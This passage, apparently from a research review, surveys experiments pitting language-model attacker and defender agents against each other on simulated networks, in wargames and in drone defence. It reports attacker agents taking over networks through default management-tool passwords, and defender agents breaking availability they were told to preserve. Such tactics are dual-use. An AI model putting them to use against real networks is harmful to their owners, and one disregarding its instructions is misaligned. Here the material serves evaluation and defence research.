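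The language-model defenders could see that an action was in progress but had no Sleep option. Rice and colleagues point to 101 decisions in which o3-mini chose to analyse a machine while its decoy was still being set up. The simulator discards any action sent while another is in progress, so many of these analyses probably never happened. Castro and colleagues called KEEP passive because it slept so often, but KEEP cannot choose Sleep. Their counts for KEEP probably came from the simulator's record, where a Sleep can mean that the defender was busy with a longer action. If so, the contrast between an active language model and a passive trained program comes partly from comparing the actions the language model chose with the actions the simulator recorded for KEEP.

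This flaw probably doesn't explain the gap in scores. A discarded analysis loses no points, and only Restores carry the extra penalty. Five defenders together make 2,500 decisions in a game, so the GPT-4o-mini team would have had to choose Restore more than four times out of five for the penalty to account for the whole gap of 2,054 points. Castro and colleagues did not publish that team's action counts, but choosing Restore that often would be very different from o3-mini's behaviour.

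Rice and colleagues also found that most of the variation in score between KEEP's games comes from randomness in its own choices. Two sets of 100 games with the same program differed by as much as 15 points. Their figures imply a typical error of about 45 points for an average over two games. That error is too small to explain a 2,000-point gap, but two games are too few for finer comparisons, such as which scripted attacker was hardest for KEEP.

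Castro and colleagues found that the choice of attacker made little difference to KEEP. In the audit, however, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 when Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker that gained control faster and kept returning to disrupt machines it already held. A defender's score therefore measures performance against a particular opponent, and both the original attacker and the new one followed fixed rules.

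The audit also found that an intruder was present for only 46% of KEEP's Restores. This isn't necessarily bad play, since in the accounts PC example it is worth restoring a machine with a 30% chance of compromise if there is no way to examine it. A simple rule given the intruders' locations, combined with KEEP's own choices, restored a machine with an intruder on it 65% of the time. But it scored 333 points less than KEEP because it kept sending Restores to busy defenders. When Rice and colleagues made the rule wait, it carried out exactly the same actions and the difference nearly disappeared.

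### Stronger models in the defender's seat

The models in Castro and colleagues' study are now old, and 2026 tests in other settings suggest that the choice of model matters a lot. *PocketAgents* (2026) tested single defender agents on a small company network against an emulated attacker that moved between machines, contacted an outside control server and tried to steal data. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five and GPT-4o-mini in two. When the agents blocked a connection, they did so 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt.

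Six trials per model can't give precise success rates, though the difference between six successes and two is suggestive. The task was also much narrower than CAGE 4. The attacker always used the same outside address, so one correct block could cut it off, and the agent didn't have to coordinate with four others for 500 steps. Defenders that face a live language-model attacker have an even harder job.

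More deliberate planning can be slow. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes an agent specialised for recovering from intrusions. The agent produced better plans than general models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but took an average of 20 minutes to plan five actions. A defender might accept that delay when cleaning up after an attack, but not while an intruder is moving from machine to machine.

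### Language models that help to train defenders

One way to avoid the delay is to use a language model only during training. It can, for example, help write the reward, which is hard to get right because training optimises the program for whatever the reward measures.

In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite rewards that human experts had set. They used a different simulator, Cyberwheel, with a network of 15 machines and a defender that could only place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The experts' version subtracted 20 points for each decoy. When asked for a more "proactive" defender, the model wrote a version that added 20 points per decoy. The researchers then asked it to keep some penalty for decoys, and its second version subtracted 5. The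 model also changed the points for the attacker's actions to represent an "aggressive" and a "stealthy" attacker.

The table shows how many steps passed before the attacker first did serious damage in all but the worst 5% of games.

| Points for the attacker's actions | Experts' reward (decoy −20) | First rewrite (decoy +20) | Second rewrite (decoy −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | 15 | 11 | 11 |
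| "Stealthy" | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| "Aggressive" | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The first rewrite never did best. When the attacker was scored with the experts' points, this rewrite produced a defender that placed many more decoys than the other two defenders but delayed the attacker less than the one from the experts' version. Rewarding a program for placing decoys encourages it to place them whether or not they help.

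Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a defender should switch between rewards depending on the attacker it faces, but their experiment doesn't support this. The attacker followed the same script in all nine cases, and only the points used in training changed. The best reward, at 18 steps, beat the experts' original by three steps. Each case's figure depends on the worst two or three of its 50 games, so even that improvement may be luck.

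*Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) describes a defending program that learns by playing CAGE Challenges 1 and 2, with small bonuses added to the simulator's reward. At intervals, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small language model, receives a summary of up to 20 recent moments when an intrusion spread to a new machine, and recommends an action for each machine. If the program later takes the recommended action in such a situation, it earns up to 0.01 extra points. The language model never acts in the game itself, and the trained program runs without it.

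| CAGE Challenge 2 attacker | Training steps | Ordinary training | With the model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to its target | 100,000 | −89.7 | −61.3 |
| Goes straight to its target | 300,000 | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| Explores first | 100,000 | −139.9 | −98.8 |
| Explores first | 300,000 | −30.4 | −28.6 |

The advice mainly sped up learning, and most of the advantage had disappeared by the end of training. Part of the advantage may also have come from a rule the researchers wrote by hand, which gave the full bonus for restoring a machine if the intrusion had spread to it and the model's latest advice did not cover it. The researchers also adapted the prompt to each attacker's habits, which a defender on a real network would not know in advance.

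## When attacking and defending agents play at the same time

A scripted attacker does the same thing whatever the defender does, but when language models play both sides, each can disrupt the other's plan. The defender may fix a flaw while the attacker is still working out how to exploit it, and the attacker may take over the software the defender uses to control its machines. Most of the detailed evidence about such contests comes from three studies led by staff of Alias Robotics. The company sells the agent software used in the studies, so the results need closer checking than most.

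### Points in a 15-minute match

In their 2025 study, Balassone and colleagues ran 23 attack-defence matches on a Hack The Box service, which closed that June. Each team had an attacking agent and a defending agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4.

A team earned 100 points for a flag that an ordinary user of the opposing machine could read, and 200 for one that only the administrator could read. It could also earn two instalments of up to 100 points for availability, each based on all the checks up to that point.

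Availability points are added to flag points, so a team that breaks its own services loses less than it would have at DEF CON, where the organisers multiplied flag points by availability. In one match, the winners captured both flags but kept only 50 of their 200 availability points, and still won by 350 to 100. Multiplying would have left them with a quarter of their flag points.

A team whose agents did nothing would score 200 if the opponent left its services alone. This helps to explain why 12 of the 23 matches were draws, nine of them at 200–200 with no flags captured. Balassone and colleagues attribute three of the 11 wins to captured flags, but flags decided only one. In the other two, each team had captured one 100-point flag, so availability decided the winner.

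### Twenty-five repairs and thirteen break-ins

The study compares the two roles across 46 entries, two for each match. An attacker succeeded if it gained working access to the opposing machine, whether or not it captured a flag. The researchers used three increasingly strict definitions of success for defenders.

| Outcome | Entries, of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 13 | 28.3% |
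| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender fixed a flaw, kept full availability and the opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

If repairs and break-ins were equally likely, a gap at least as large as 25 to 13 would appear about 2% of the time (p = 0.0193). That calculation treats the 46 entries as independent, although both teams in a match face the same machine. A simple match-by-match comparison gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the gap is probably real.

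Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between the 13 break-ins and either of the stricter counts of successful defences. They describe this as near-parity, but their results don't show that the two rates are equal. They estimate that the attackers' true success rate could be anywhere from 14 percentage points below the defenders' to 22 points above it when services have to stay up, and from 4 points below to 30 points above under the strictest definition. A study would need about 155 entries for each role to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 28% and 15%. The platform closed before the researchers could run more matches, though they could have afforded to at about $4 per team for each match.

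The strictest definition also links the two counts, because every break-in adds one to the attackers' total and rules out one complete defence. An attacker's failure to find the flaw helps the defender qualify, even if the defender did nothing to cause it. Under this definition, 26 of the 46 entries count for neither side, and defenders succeeded only about half as often as attackers. If a successful defence meant only that nobody got in, defenders would have succeeded in 33 entries (72%), far more often than attackers.

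The match results also contain no evidence that repairs kept attackers out. Opponents broke into eight of the 25 machines on which the defender had fixed something (32%) and five of the other 21 (24%). Some repairs probably came too late or fixed a flaw the attacker wasn't using. Machines with obvious flaws may also be easier both to repair and to break into. Defenders kept full availability in 11 of the 25 cases where they made repairs and 14 of the 21 where they made none. Balassone and colleagues observed that defenders often changed settings that were not vulnerable, such as those for remote login, and lost availability points as a result.

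### Two different jobs

Even with thousands of matches, these percentages would not show which role suits a language model better, because the tasks are so different. The defender had the administrator's password and the source code of its services, while the attacker had only a network address. The defender needed one repair to be counted as successful, but the attacker had to find a flaw and exploit it from outside. Both had 15 minutes. With an hour, more attackers would probably get in, although the model would be no better at attacking.

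The agents also needed some human help. People had to suggest alternatives when some attackers could not get a standard networking tool to work, and they redirected agents that had lost focus. The second team won nine of the 11 decisive matches, although both teams used the same model and setup. A split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 15. The researchers did not vary the order in which the agents started, which may have favoured one side.

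In one match, a defender stopped a live attacker. The first team's defender fixed three flaws, two of them in its web application. It then read the server's logs, saw that the opponent's attempts were producing errors, and concluded that its repairs had worked. The second team's defender found one of the same flaws, but only after the first team's attacker had used it to get in. Neither team captured a flag and all services stayed up, so the match was officially a 200–200 draw.

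For most failed attacks, the researchers could not tell whether the defence had worked. Hack The Box did not tell them which flaws each machine contained, so they could not rule out that the attacker had made a mistake or missed the flaw.

### Where to put the defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* avoids some of these problems by running the same attack with and without a defender. Alias Robotics ran the study with CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies practice networks to armed forces and businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker, and the defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that Alias Robotics offers to customers who want to keep their data on their own machines.

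The first tests used two networks from MHBench, an open collection of practice networks, and lasted 60 minutes. The researchers tried three defences: a single agent on one machine that seemed to lie on the attacker's route, a separate agent on every machine, and one agent with administrator access to the whole network.

| Defender agents | Flags lost on the 6-machine network | Flags lost on the 30-machine network |
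|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 | 0 |

The choice of defender model made almost no difference to these results.

Guarding one machine did little because the attacker had other ways in. On the small network, the attacker ignored the defended web server and entered through a second one with the same flaw. The large network had ten equivalent web servers, so a defender on one left nine open. Another defender guarded a database that the attacker never reached.

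On the large network, the best result from guarding a single machine was 18 flags lost instead of 20, and it was an accident. A defender on a web server blocked every incoming connection, including its own. This took the server offline and also cut off the attacker's route to an employee's machine.

The perfect scores have a similar weakness. On the large network, the defenders blocked incoming connections on all the machines, which made every server unreachable. They had been instructed to keep services running, but the study did not score availability. A contest that multiplied points by availability would have given this defence a score of zero. The result shows that an agent can shut down a network before an attacker gets far, but defenders normally have to protect a network while people are using it.

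On the small network, the defenders were fast enough, securing the machines in 3 to 15 minutes, while an attacker facing no defenders took 29 minutes to capture its first flag. A single controlling agent cost $1.31 with Opus 4.6 on the large network, compared with $63 for 30 separate agents.

The study's summary makes the defenders look better than the results do. It gives the attacker's success rate against defenders as 0% to 55%, but the attacker took 60% to 70% of the flags when a defender guarded only one machine. The paper also reports that the best defence cut the attacker's success from 100% to 0% on both networks, although the attacker took only two thirds of the flags when the large network had no defender. Alias Robotics' press release *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026), which promotes its software for national cyber defence, lists a fall from 100% to 0% as its first key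 finding.

### Attacks that last for hours

The same study then used two larger networks that CYBER RANGES had built for professional exercises. The "enterprise" network has about 20 machines and represents a technology company. The "military" network has about 15 machines, divided between a healthcare provider and a government agency, each behind its own firewalls.

Here the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had a map of the network, administrators' passwords and access to the monitoring systems. The attacker knew only the addresses of the outward-facing machines.

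| Network | Defender | Machines captured | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 6 of 13 | 5 h 4 min |
| Enterprise | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Military | None | 3, 8, 3 and 16 in four sessions | 4 to 22 h each |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 h 53 min |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 | 4 h 39 min |

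(The 16 machines include some outside the 15 in the original plan.)

Opus 4.6 began its defence of the enterprise network well, changing the passwords of all the company's Windows accounts and blocking the attacker's address after thousands of failed logins. But it left the factory password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands that changed the other passwords. The attacker logged in there, read an administrator's new password in the logs and used it to take control of the company's accounts.

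The smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, but it achieved less. It started 66 helper agents, most of which worked on the wrong problems, and changed none of the Windows passwords. In the fourth hour, it turned off password login on its own machine without setting up another way in, which locked it out for the rest of the run. The lockout probably mattered little, because the attacker had taken control of the Windows accounts more than two hours earlier.

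On the military network, Opus 4.6 removed malicious software planted as part of the exercise's backstory and added 17 firewall rules before the attack. It noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The smaller model set its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls, watched the wrong part of the network and never noticed the attack. It lost no machines either. The researchers mainly credit precautions already in place, such as strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

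If a defender that missed the whole attack can get a perfect result, the other defender's perfect result is weak evidence of its skill. The defended runs were also short. Without a defender, the attacker took only three machines in about four hours and needed a 22-hour session to take the whole network.

Each combination of network and defender model was run only once. Two undefended attacks on the enterprise network captured 6 and 11 machines, a difference partly due to some workstations crashing during the first. The fall from 11 to 6 with Opus 4.6 defending is no larger than that difference. The attacker also took much longer against Opus 4.6, which is better evidence that the defender slowed it, but this also comes from a single run.

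*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes a study that repeated the same attack 100 times per agent and found success rates between 25% and 85%, depending on the model. If an attack succeeds half the time and the defender has no effect, one undefended run followed by one defended run would still produce a success and then a failure a quarter of the time.

### Five imitated hacking groups

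*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 more runs on the same two networks. Opus 4.6 was again the attacker, this time instructed to imitate one of five hacking groups that analysts link to governments. The defenders were the same two models, again with a 30-minute head start, and each run lasted about six hours.

The study was mainly about whether investigators can still identify a group by its methods. It found that all 20 attacks began with the same scanning and password guessing, and that differences appeared only in those that got further. The study is useful for comparing attackers with defenders because it repeats each pairing of network and defender five times, although with different instructions each time.

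| Group imitated | Enterprise: Opus 4.6 defending | Enterprise: alias2-mini defending | Military: Opus 4.6 defending | Military: alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 (Russia) | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| APT29 (Russia) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| APT41 (China) | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| APT44 (Russia) | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Lazarus (North Korea) | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are counts of captured machines. The study classes all ten enterprise runs as compromises, nine military runs as successful defences and one military run as a stalemate. These labels are not fully consistent, because an enterprise run with two captured machines is classed as a compromise and a military run with two is classed as a successful defence. Neither run fits the study's own rules, which require control of the Windows domain or at least three machines for a compromise and allow at most one captured machine for a defence.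 In the military run, the attacker got through only after the defender's session had ended. Relabelling the runs would not remove the large difference between the networks.

In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker used the defender's own management tool, Velociraptor, which lets administrators run commands on many machines from one place. The tool still had its default password, so the attackers logged in and sent their own commands, which looked like ordinary administration. The instructions for imitating the groups did not mention this move. All five groups were the same model with the same tools, facing the same unchanged password, though the study presents their arriving at the same idea as striking.

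Noticing an attack early did not reliably help. The defender that was quickest to notice its attacker, after eight minutes, still lost all 12 machines. Another never noticed the attacker, which took control of the whole Windows domain in 84 minutes. Some defenders also created new problems. One used a script to secure its workstations but left a readable password on them, which the attacker found. Another caused five incidents by making overly aggressive changes.

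### Network layout or poor judgement

Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout was the dominant factor, because neither the group the attacker imitated nor the defender's model changed who won. In one passage they call layout the only factor. The evidence can't support that, since the 20 runs covered only two networks.

These two networks differ in their passwords as well as their layout. The enterprise network had factory passwords on its security tools, the same passwords on several systems, and Windows accounts whose stored passwords an intruder could recover. The military network had stronger passwords and stricter barriers between its parts. The paper calls the enterprise network "flat", yet it describes seven segments there and six in the military network. The strictness of the barriers between segments may have mattered, but so may the passwords. Researchers could test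 this by swapping the two networks' passwords.

According to the same paper, the most effective thing any defender did was change the factory passwords on security tools. This depended on the defender's decisions rather than the layout. Defenders had half an hour before the attack began, so those who left the passwords unchanged had enough time to change them. Several worked on accounts and firewalls but overlooked the systems that could control all the other machines, which a good defender would have secured first.

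The choice of defending model also affected the damage. The enterprise network lost an average of 4.6 machines with Opus 4.6 defending and 9.8 with alias2-mini, and alias2-mini lost more against each of the five imitated groups. If the two models were equally good, one of them would do worse against all five only about one time in 16. On this evidence, the network largely determined whether the attacker won under the study's definition, and the defender's choices affected how many machines the attacker captured.

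The head start can't explain the contrast between the networks, since defenders had it on both. But it may have improved their results on both, and no run tested them without it. Real defenders usually have much longer to prepare, but they don't know when an attack will begin, and an intruder may already be inside, a case Balassone and colleagues say they did not test.

They also argue that longer runs would have ended the same way, because the attackers in the military runs had started to repeat themselves. The earlier undefended attacks make this doubtful. In those attacks, the attacker captured the whole military network only in a 22-hour session, after it cracked a shared administrator's password that opened six more machines. A defender that lasts six hours could therefore still lose within a day.

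Another limitation is that the attackers were noisy, with more than 80,000 password guesses in one run. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* acknowledges that they were noisy even though they were told to be stealthy. Its results therefore probably overstate how easily a defender would notice a careful intruder.

### Evidence from other contests

Little independent evidence comes from contests between agents. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports on 466 such matches, 20 times as many as Balassone and colleagues had in 2025. It objects that most published scores come from models working alone.

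Claude has also been tested against human attackers. In March 2025, Anthropic entered it as a defending team in a regional contest for American students. Teams had to keep a network running over 16 hours while specialists attacked it, and Claude came sixth of nine. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported the result, but other people designed and scored the contest.

A year later, two Anthropic research fellows entered a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents in a regional final. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026) describes the event from the attacking side. The agents defended the same infrastructure as the student teams and received the same additional tasks during the match. This format allows a comparison between agents and people doing the same job against the same attackers, which none of the Alias Robotics studies provides.

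Such attackers may also be harder to anticipate. In The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a leader of the attacking team at the national final says his team is expected to bring custom malware that the defenders have never seen.

Other exercises score more of a defender's work. Garside, in *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, describes a British military exercise whose scoring covers availability, detection, reporting and the restoration of damaged systems. Garside works for Elastic, which supplied security software for the event. A defender that loses some machines but detects the intrusion and recovers would earn credit there, but would appear to have failed if the score only counted captured machines.

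Agents can also take turns. In *RvB* (2026), an attacker looks for a flaw and writes a report, which a defender uses to repair the source code. The defender then restarts the service to check that it still works, and may retry a failed repair up to three times. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the same method and also measures how much service is lost through excessive defence, which the MHBench results do not include. Real intruders do not report the flaws they find to their victims, so the method tests how well an organisation can use its own attacker to find and fix flaws before somebody else finds them. The attacker also runs on Alias Robotics' software, although the company's own defenders are not used.

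RAND points out that live defenders add complexity and cost to a test, and that the result depends on their skill. This makes the result harder to interpret, because an attacker that beats a defender that never changed the factory password on its monitoring system might lose to a more careful one.

### Does either side have an advantage?

Before these experiments, Guo, Potter and others at the University of California, Berkeley, had argued that advanced AI currently favours attackers. Balassone and colleagues summarise the argument in four points. An attacker needs only one working way in, while a defender has to block them all. Repairs cost more than attacks and take longer to deploy, for example in hospitals that update their systems slowly. Attackers can fail and try again. Defenders also have to keep systems reliable and available, which limits the risks they can take.

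The first point is strong when the attacker's only goal is to get in. Suppose a network has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker enter, and the defender has an independent 95% chance of fixing each. The chance that at least one flaw remains is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Once inside, the attacker usually has more steps to complete, and the defender may need to catch it only once to stop it. If ten steps remain and each has a 10% chance of ending the attack, the attacker completes them all 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the time. Multiplying this by the 64% chance of getting in gives an overall chance of about 22%. If the target is only two steps away, the overall chance is about 52%. In this example, the attacker and the rate of repair stay the same, so the length of the route inside the network determines which side is more likely to win. This is a good reason to take layout seriously,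 although the 20 runs do not isolate its effect.

The calculation assumes that detecting an attack ends it. In practice, the defender also has to respond correctly, and the defender that noticed its attacker after eight minutes failed to do so.

DARPA reports that finding and repairing flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge cost an average of about $152 per task, which weakens the claim that repairs must be expensive to produce. Deployment can still be slow, because a hospital has to test a repair and find a time to install it.

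In reply to the Berkeley argument, Balassone and colleagues report that agents attacked and defended about equally well under the same conditions. But their matches left out much of what the argument covers, since defenders could install repairs at once, attackers had only 15 minutes to retry, and each machine was a single target. The matches do support the argument's point about availability, because the defenders' success rate fell from 54% to 24% when services had to stay up.

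They also suggest that language models are naturally better defenders, because recognising a known pattern is easier for them than inventing an attack. But the defenders also had passwords and access to source code, which explain the higher repair rate just as well. Later results also weaken the claim that language models lack inventiveness. GPT-6.2 Astra built its own tools to get through AISI's hardened network, even though nobody had planned a route through it.

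*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* claims instead that contests between agents will remain balanced as models improve because both sides benefit, but they may not benefit equally. When Opus 4.6 played both sides in the 2026 studies, the attacker won every enterprise run and lost every military one, by the researchers' definitions. A better model might find a forgotten password faster as an attacker, or remember to change it as a defender, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger.

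The three studies do not establish a general advantage for either side. The attackers did well where factory and reused passwords gave them control of many machines. The defenders did well when they could prepare first, and their most complete victories came on a network where they did not have to keep services available. The most useful next experiment would keep the network and both models the same, score availability, and repeat the attack many times, giving the defenders head starts ranging from none to several days.

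## Reasoning about an opponent, and being deceived by one

An agent can win by reacting to attacks or by predicting them, so a win alone doesn't show which it did. Claude Opus 4.6 was reacting when it blocked an address that had just made thousands of failed logins. It would have been predicting an attack if it had also changed the factory password on its monitoring system, expecting an intruder to want the logs stored there.

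### A test that separates the two

An experimenter can test whether an agent predicts its opponent by changing the opponent's policy, keeping the network, prompts and time limit the same, and checking whether the agent's play changes in the right direction. In the earlier game with two servers, a successful attack gains 3 points on payroll and 1 on the website, and an attack on the watched server gains nothing. The website is the better target against a defender that watches payroll 90% of the time (0.9 points on average, compared with 0.3 for payroll), but payroll is better against the careless defender, which watches each server half the time. An agent that plays the same way against both defenders is not taking the defender into account.

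A change in the right direction can still come from a simple habit, such as repeating whatever worked last time. Suppose the defender alternates between guarding payroll one day and the website the next. An attacker that always attacks the server left unguarded the day before finds it guarded every time and gains nothing. An attacker that has noticed the pattern gains 3 and 1 on alternate days, or 2 a day on average. The equilibrium mix gains an average of 0.75 a day against this defender, as it does against any other.

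In CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues changed only the attacker and measured how far the defender's score fell, but the defender was a trained program rather than a language model. The experiments with language models test parts of the ability to reason about an opponent, usually while changing several other things at once.

### Games in which the players choose prompts

Game theory normally assumes that a player chooses a move, or probabilities for several moves. Somebody who deploys a language-model agent chooses a prompt, and the model turns it into moves. Zhu defines a "Nash game" for such players. Each side has a set of possible prompts, and its model converts a prompt and any private information into probabilities for the available moves. A pair of prompts (x*, y*) is an equilibrium if the attacker's average payoff satisfies

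payoff(x*, y*) ≥ payoff(x, y*) for every prompt x the attacker could use instead

and the same holds for the defender's payoff and prompts.

Suppose each side in the two-server game has only two prompts. The table shows the attacker's average gain.

| | Defender's prompt A: model watches payroll 90% of the time | Defender's prompt B: model watches payroll 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's prompt A: model tries payroll 80% of the time** | 0.42 | 0.64 |
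| **Attacker's prompt B: model tries payroll 20% of the time** | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The attacker does better with prompt B whatever the defender does, and the defender's best reply is its own prompt B. This pair of prompts is an equilibrium in Zhu's sense but not an ordinary equilibrium, because an attacker that could set its own probabilities would always try the website and gain 0.8.

A game over prompts may have no equilibrium, whereas an ordinary game with finitely many moves always has one if players may choose their moves at random. Suppose the defender's prompt B made its model watch payroll only half the time. The attacker would then gain 1.30 with prompt A and 0.70 with prompt B, and in every cell of the table one side would want to switch prompts. Choosing between prompts at random would restore an equilibrium, but Zhu's definition gives each side a single prompt. An equilibrium over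 prompts is also fragile. Zhu notes that small changes in wording can greatly change behaviour, and a new version of the model could do the same.

In Zhu's version of a Stackelberg game, the leader commits first by choosing a prompt, from which its model writes a message. The follower reads the message and chooses its own prompt, from which its model produces an action. An equilibrium consists of the leader's prompt and a rule that gives the follower's best prompt for every possible message, where the leader anticipates that rule when choosing. The game describes phishing emails well, and also decoys, which are in effect false messages about what a machine is. However, the theory assumes that the leader can work out the follower's best response to any message, and there are far too many possible messages to check.

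### A wargame with and without a clock

*Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models directly against each other with STAR, a wargame benchmark played on a 15-by-15 grid of hexagons, with no computer network involved. Two models command identical armies, see only part of the map, and move, attack or take territory until one side wins or time runs out. Each model plays every other one. The turn-based version sets no limit on thinking time, while in the real-time version the game continues as a model thinks.

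Two models took part both in a "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, and in an ordinary version.

| Model | Turn-based win rate | Real-time win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, thinking | 100% | 21% |
| Kimi-K2, ordinary | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary | 23% | 73% |

The two columns come from different sets of opponents, so results are comparable only within a column. Thinking helped both models when thinking time did not count, but hurt both in real time. Li and colleagues counted 492 actions per game for the ordinary Qwen3-30B and 95 for the thinking version. The ordinary version made more invalid moves (31% compared with 19%), but acting five times as often more than made up for that. Speed also depends on the computers that run the model. GLM-4.6 came first in real time, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to fast servers.

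Many of the turn-based win rates are exact thirteenths, and each model had 13 opponents, so each pair may have played only about once. A gap between 100% and 14% can still be meaningful with so few games, but the order of models in the middle of the table may be due to chance.

STAR provides weaker evidence on whether models predict an opponent's moves. Li and colleagues describe one model withdrawing a wounded archer behind its infantry, and another directing three units at a single valuable enemy while ignoring closer ones. A model could choose either move from the positions on the map, without predicting what the opponent will do next. Win rates cannot show whether a model is making such predictions either, because a new opponent differs in skill, speed and style at once.

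Slow reasoning is less of a handicap in a six-hour intrusion than in a 15-minute match, and it is no handicap in a simulator that waits for each answer. Such a simulator makes slow models look better than they would on a live network.

### Defenders against disguised drones

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, October 2026) contains the clearest test of how a warning about the opponent changes play. In its simulation, language models steered four defending drones around a protected area while two or four intruders, also run by a language model, tried to enter within 40 seconds. The game simulates a physical intrusion, so the results apply to computer networks only by analogy.

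The main experiment compared three ways of dividing the work. In one team, a commander assigned every task. In another, each defender bid for tasks and a fixed auction procedure resolved conflicts. In the third, each defender took whichever task it had rated highest, without consulting the others. All three teams used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, and the full experiment covered 900 episodes. When no defender sent false reports, intruders got in during 32% of episodes against the commander's team, 15% against the auction team and 29% against the independent defenders.

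The auction worked mainly because it stopped defenders from chasing the same target. With a perfect radio link, two or more independent defenders shared a task in 68% of checks, while those in the auction team never did. The commander also avoided duplication, but it waited for intruders to appear and almost never looked for unseen ones, assigning a search in only 16 of 39,077 orders.

When the cheap model was given control of the weights in the bidding formula and allowed to drop intruders altogether, the auction team's breach rate rose from 15% to 53%. The team spent less effort searching and covering the area. On the hardest setting with a perfect link, GPT-6.1 Sol with the same freedom let intruders through in 7 of 30 episodes, compared with 23 for the cheap model.

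Ullah and colleagues then added a bird and two civilian drones, and gave the defenders' models pictures of everything in the air. In some episodes they changed only the intruders' pictures, which now showed drones built from stuffed birds. In a further set, they added a sentence to the prompt warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds. The table gives the results for GPT-6.1 Sol over five episodes with four intruders each.

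| | Undisguised | Disguised | Disguised, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction team: decisions that dropped an intruder | 1% | 59% | 0% |
| Auction team: intruders destroyed, of 20 | 20 | 4 | 14 |
| Commander: decisions that dropped an intruder | 16% | 61% | 25% |
| Commander: intruders destroyed, of 20 | 14 | 2 | 14 |

The models had enough information to see through the disguise. Some of the pictures showed a person holding the drone. The models also received each object's speed, and the intruders often flew faster than any bird can. Depending on the team, the defenders still dropped or neglected between 10% and 56% of the intruders flying at such speeds.

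The warning changed only what the defenders knew about the opponent. GPT-6.1 Sol's play moved in the right direction, but the cheap model's mostly did not, and its commander still left intruders unassigned in 42% of decisions. GPT-6.1 Sol's change from 59% to 0% is large, but five episodes are very few. Leaving no intruders unassigned is also only half of a good response, since a defender that chases every bird would score just as well on that measure. The warning also named the exact trick, so the model did not have to think of it.

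The simulation pauses while a model answers, then counts each answer as taking a tenth of a second. The cheap model actually took about 2 seconds per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol took 5.7, so in 40 seconds of real time the cheap model would have made about 20 decisions and GPT-6.1 Sol about 7. STAR suggests that such a difference in speed could cancel out much of the stronger model's advantage.

### Writing down a mixed strategy

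A defender that hides decoys must place them unpredictably, because an attacker that can guess their locations will avoid them. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) models this as a zero-sum game on an attack graph. The attacker picks a route to a valuable machine, and the defender puts one honeypot, a decoy that records whoever touches it, on one of the connections. After a machine leaves the network, a language model must give a new probability for each possible honeypot placement.

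The researchers scored each answer by its exploitability gap, which is the defender's extra loss, compared with equilibrium, against an attacker that knows the defender's probabilities and responds perfectly. In the two-server game, a defender that watches each server half the time can lose 1.5 on average, compared with 0.75 at equilibrium, so its gap is 0.75. The games in the study have much larger payoffs, so their gaps are larger too. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples, used about 1,000 solved games, and the test used 1,524 others.

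| Method | Gap, all games | Gap when the lost machine was on an attack route | Gap when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Equal probability for every placement | 480 | 451 | 497 |
| Most central connections first | 636 | 563 | 679 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, not fine-tuned | 511 | 531 | 499 |
| Mistral-7B, not fine-tuned | 598 | 532 | 636 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 217 | 433 | 91 |
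| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 257 | 480 | 128 |

None of the ten models without fine-tuning did better than giving every placement the same probability, which takes no reasoning, but five of the six fine-tuned models did. Sayed and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the models which changes to the network matter.

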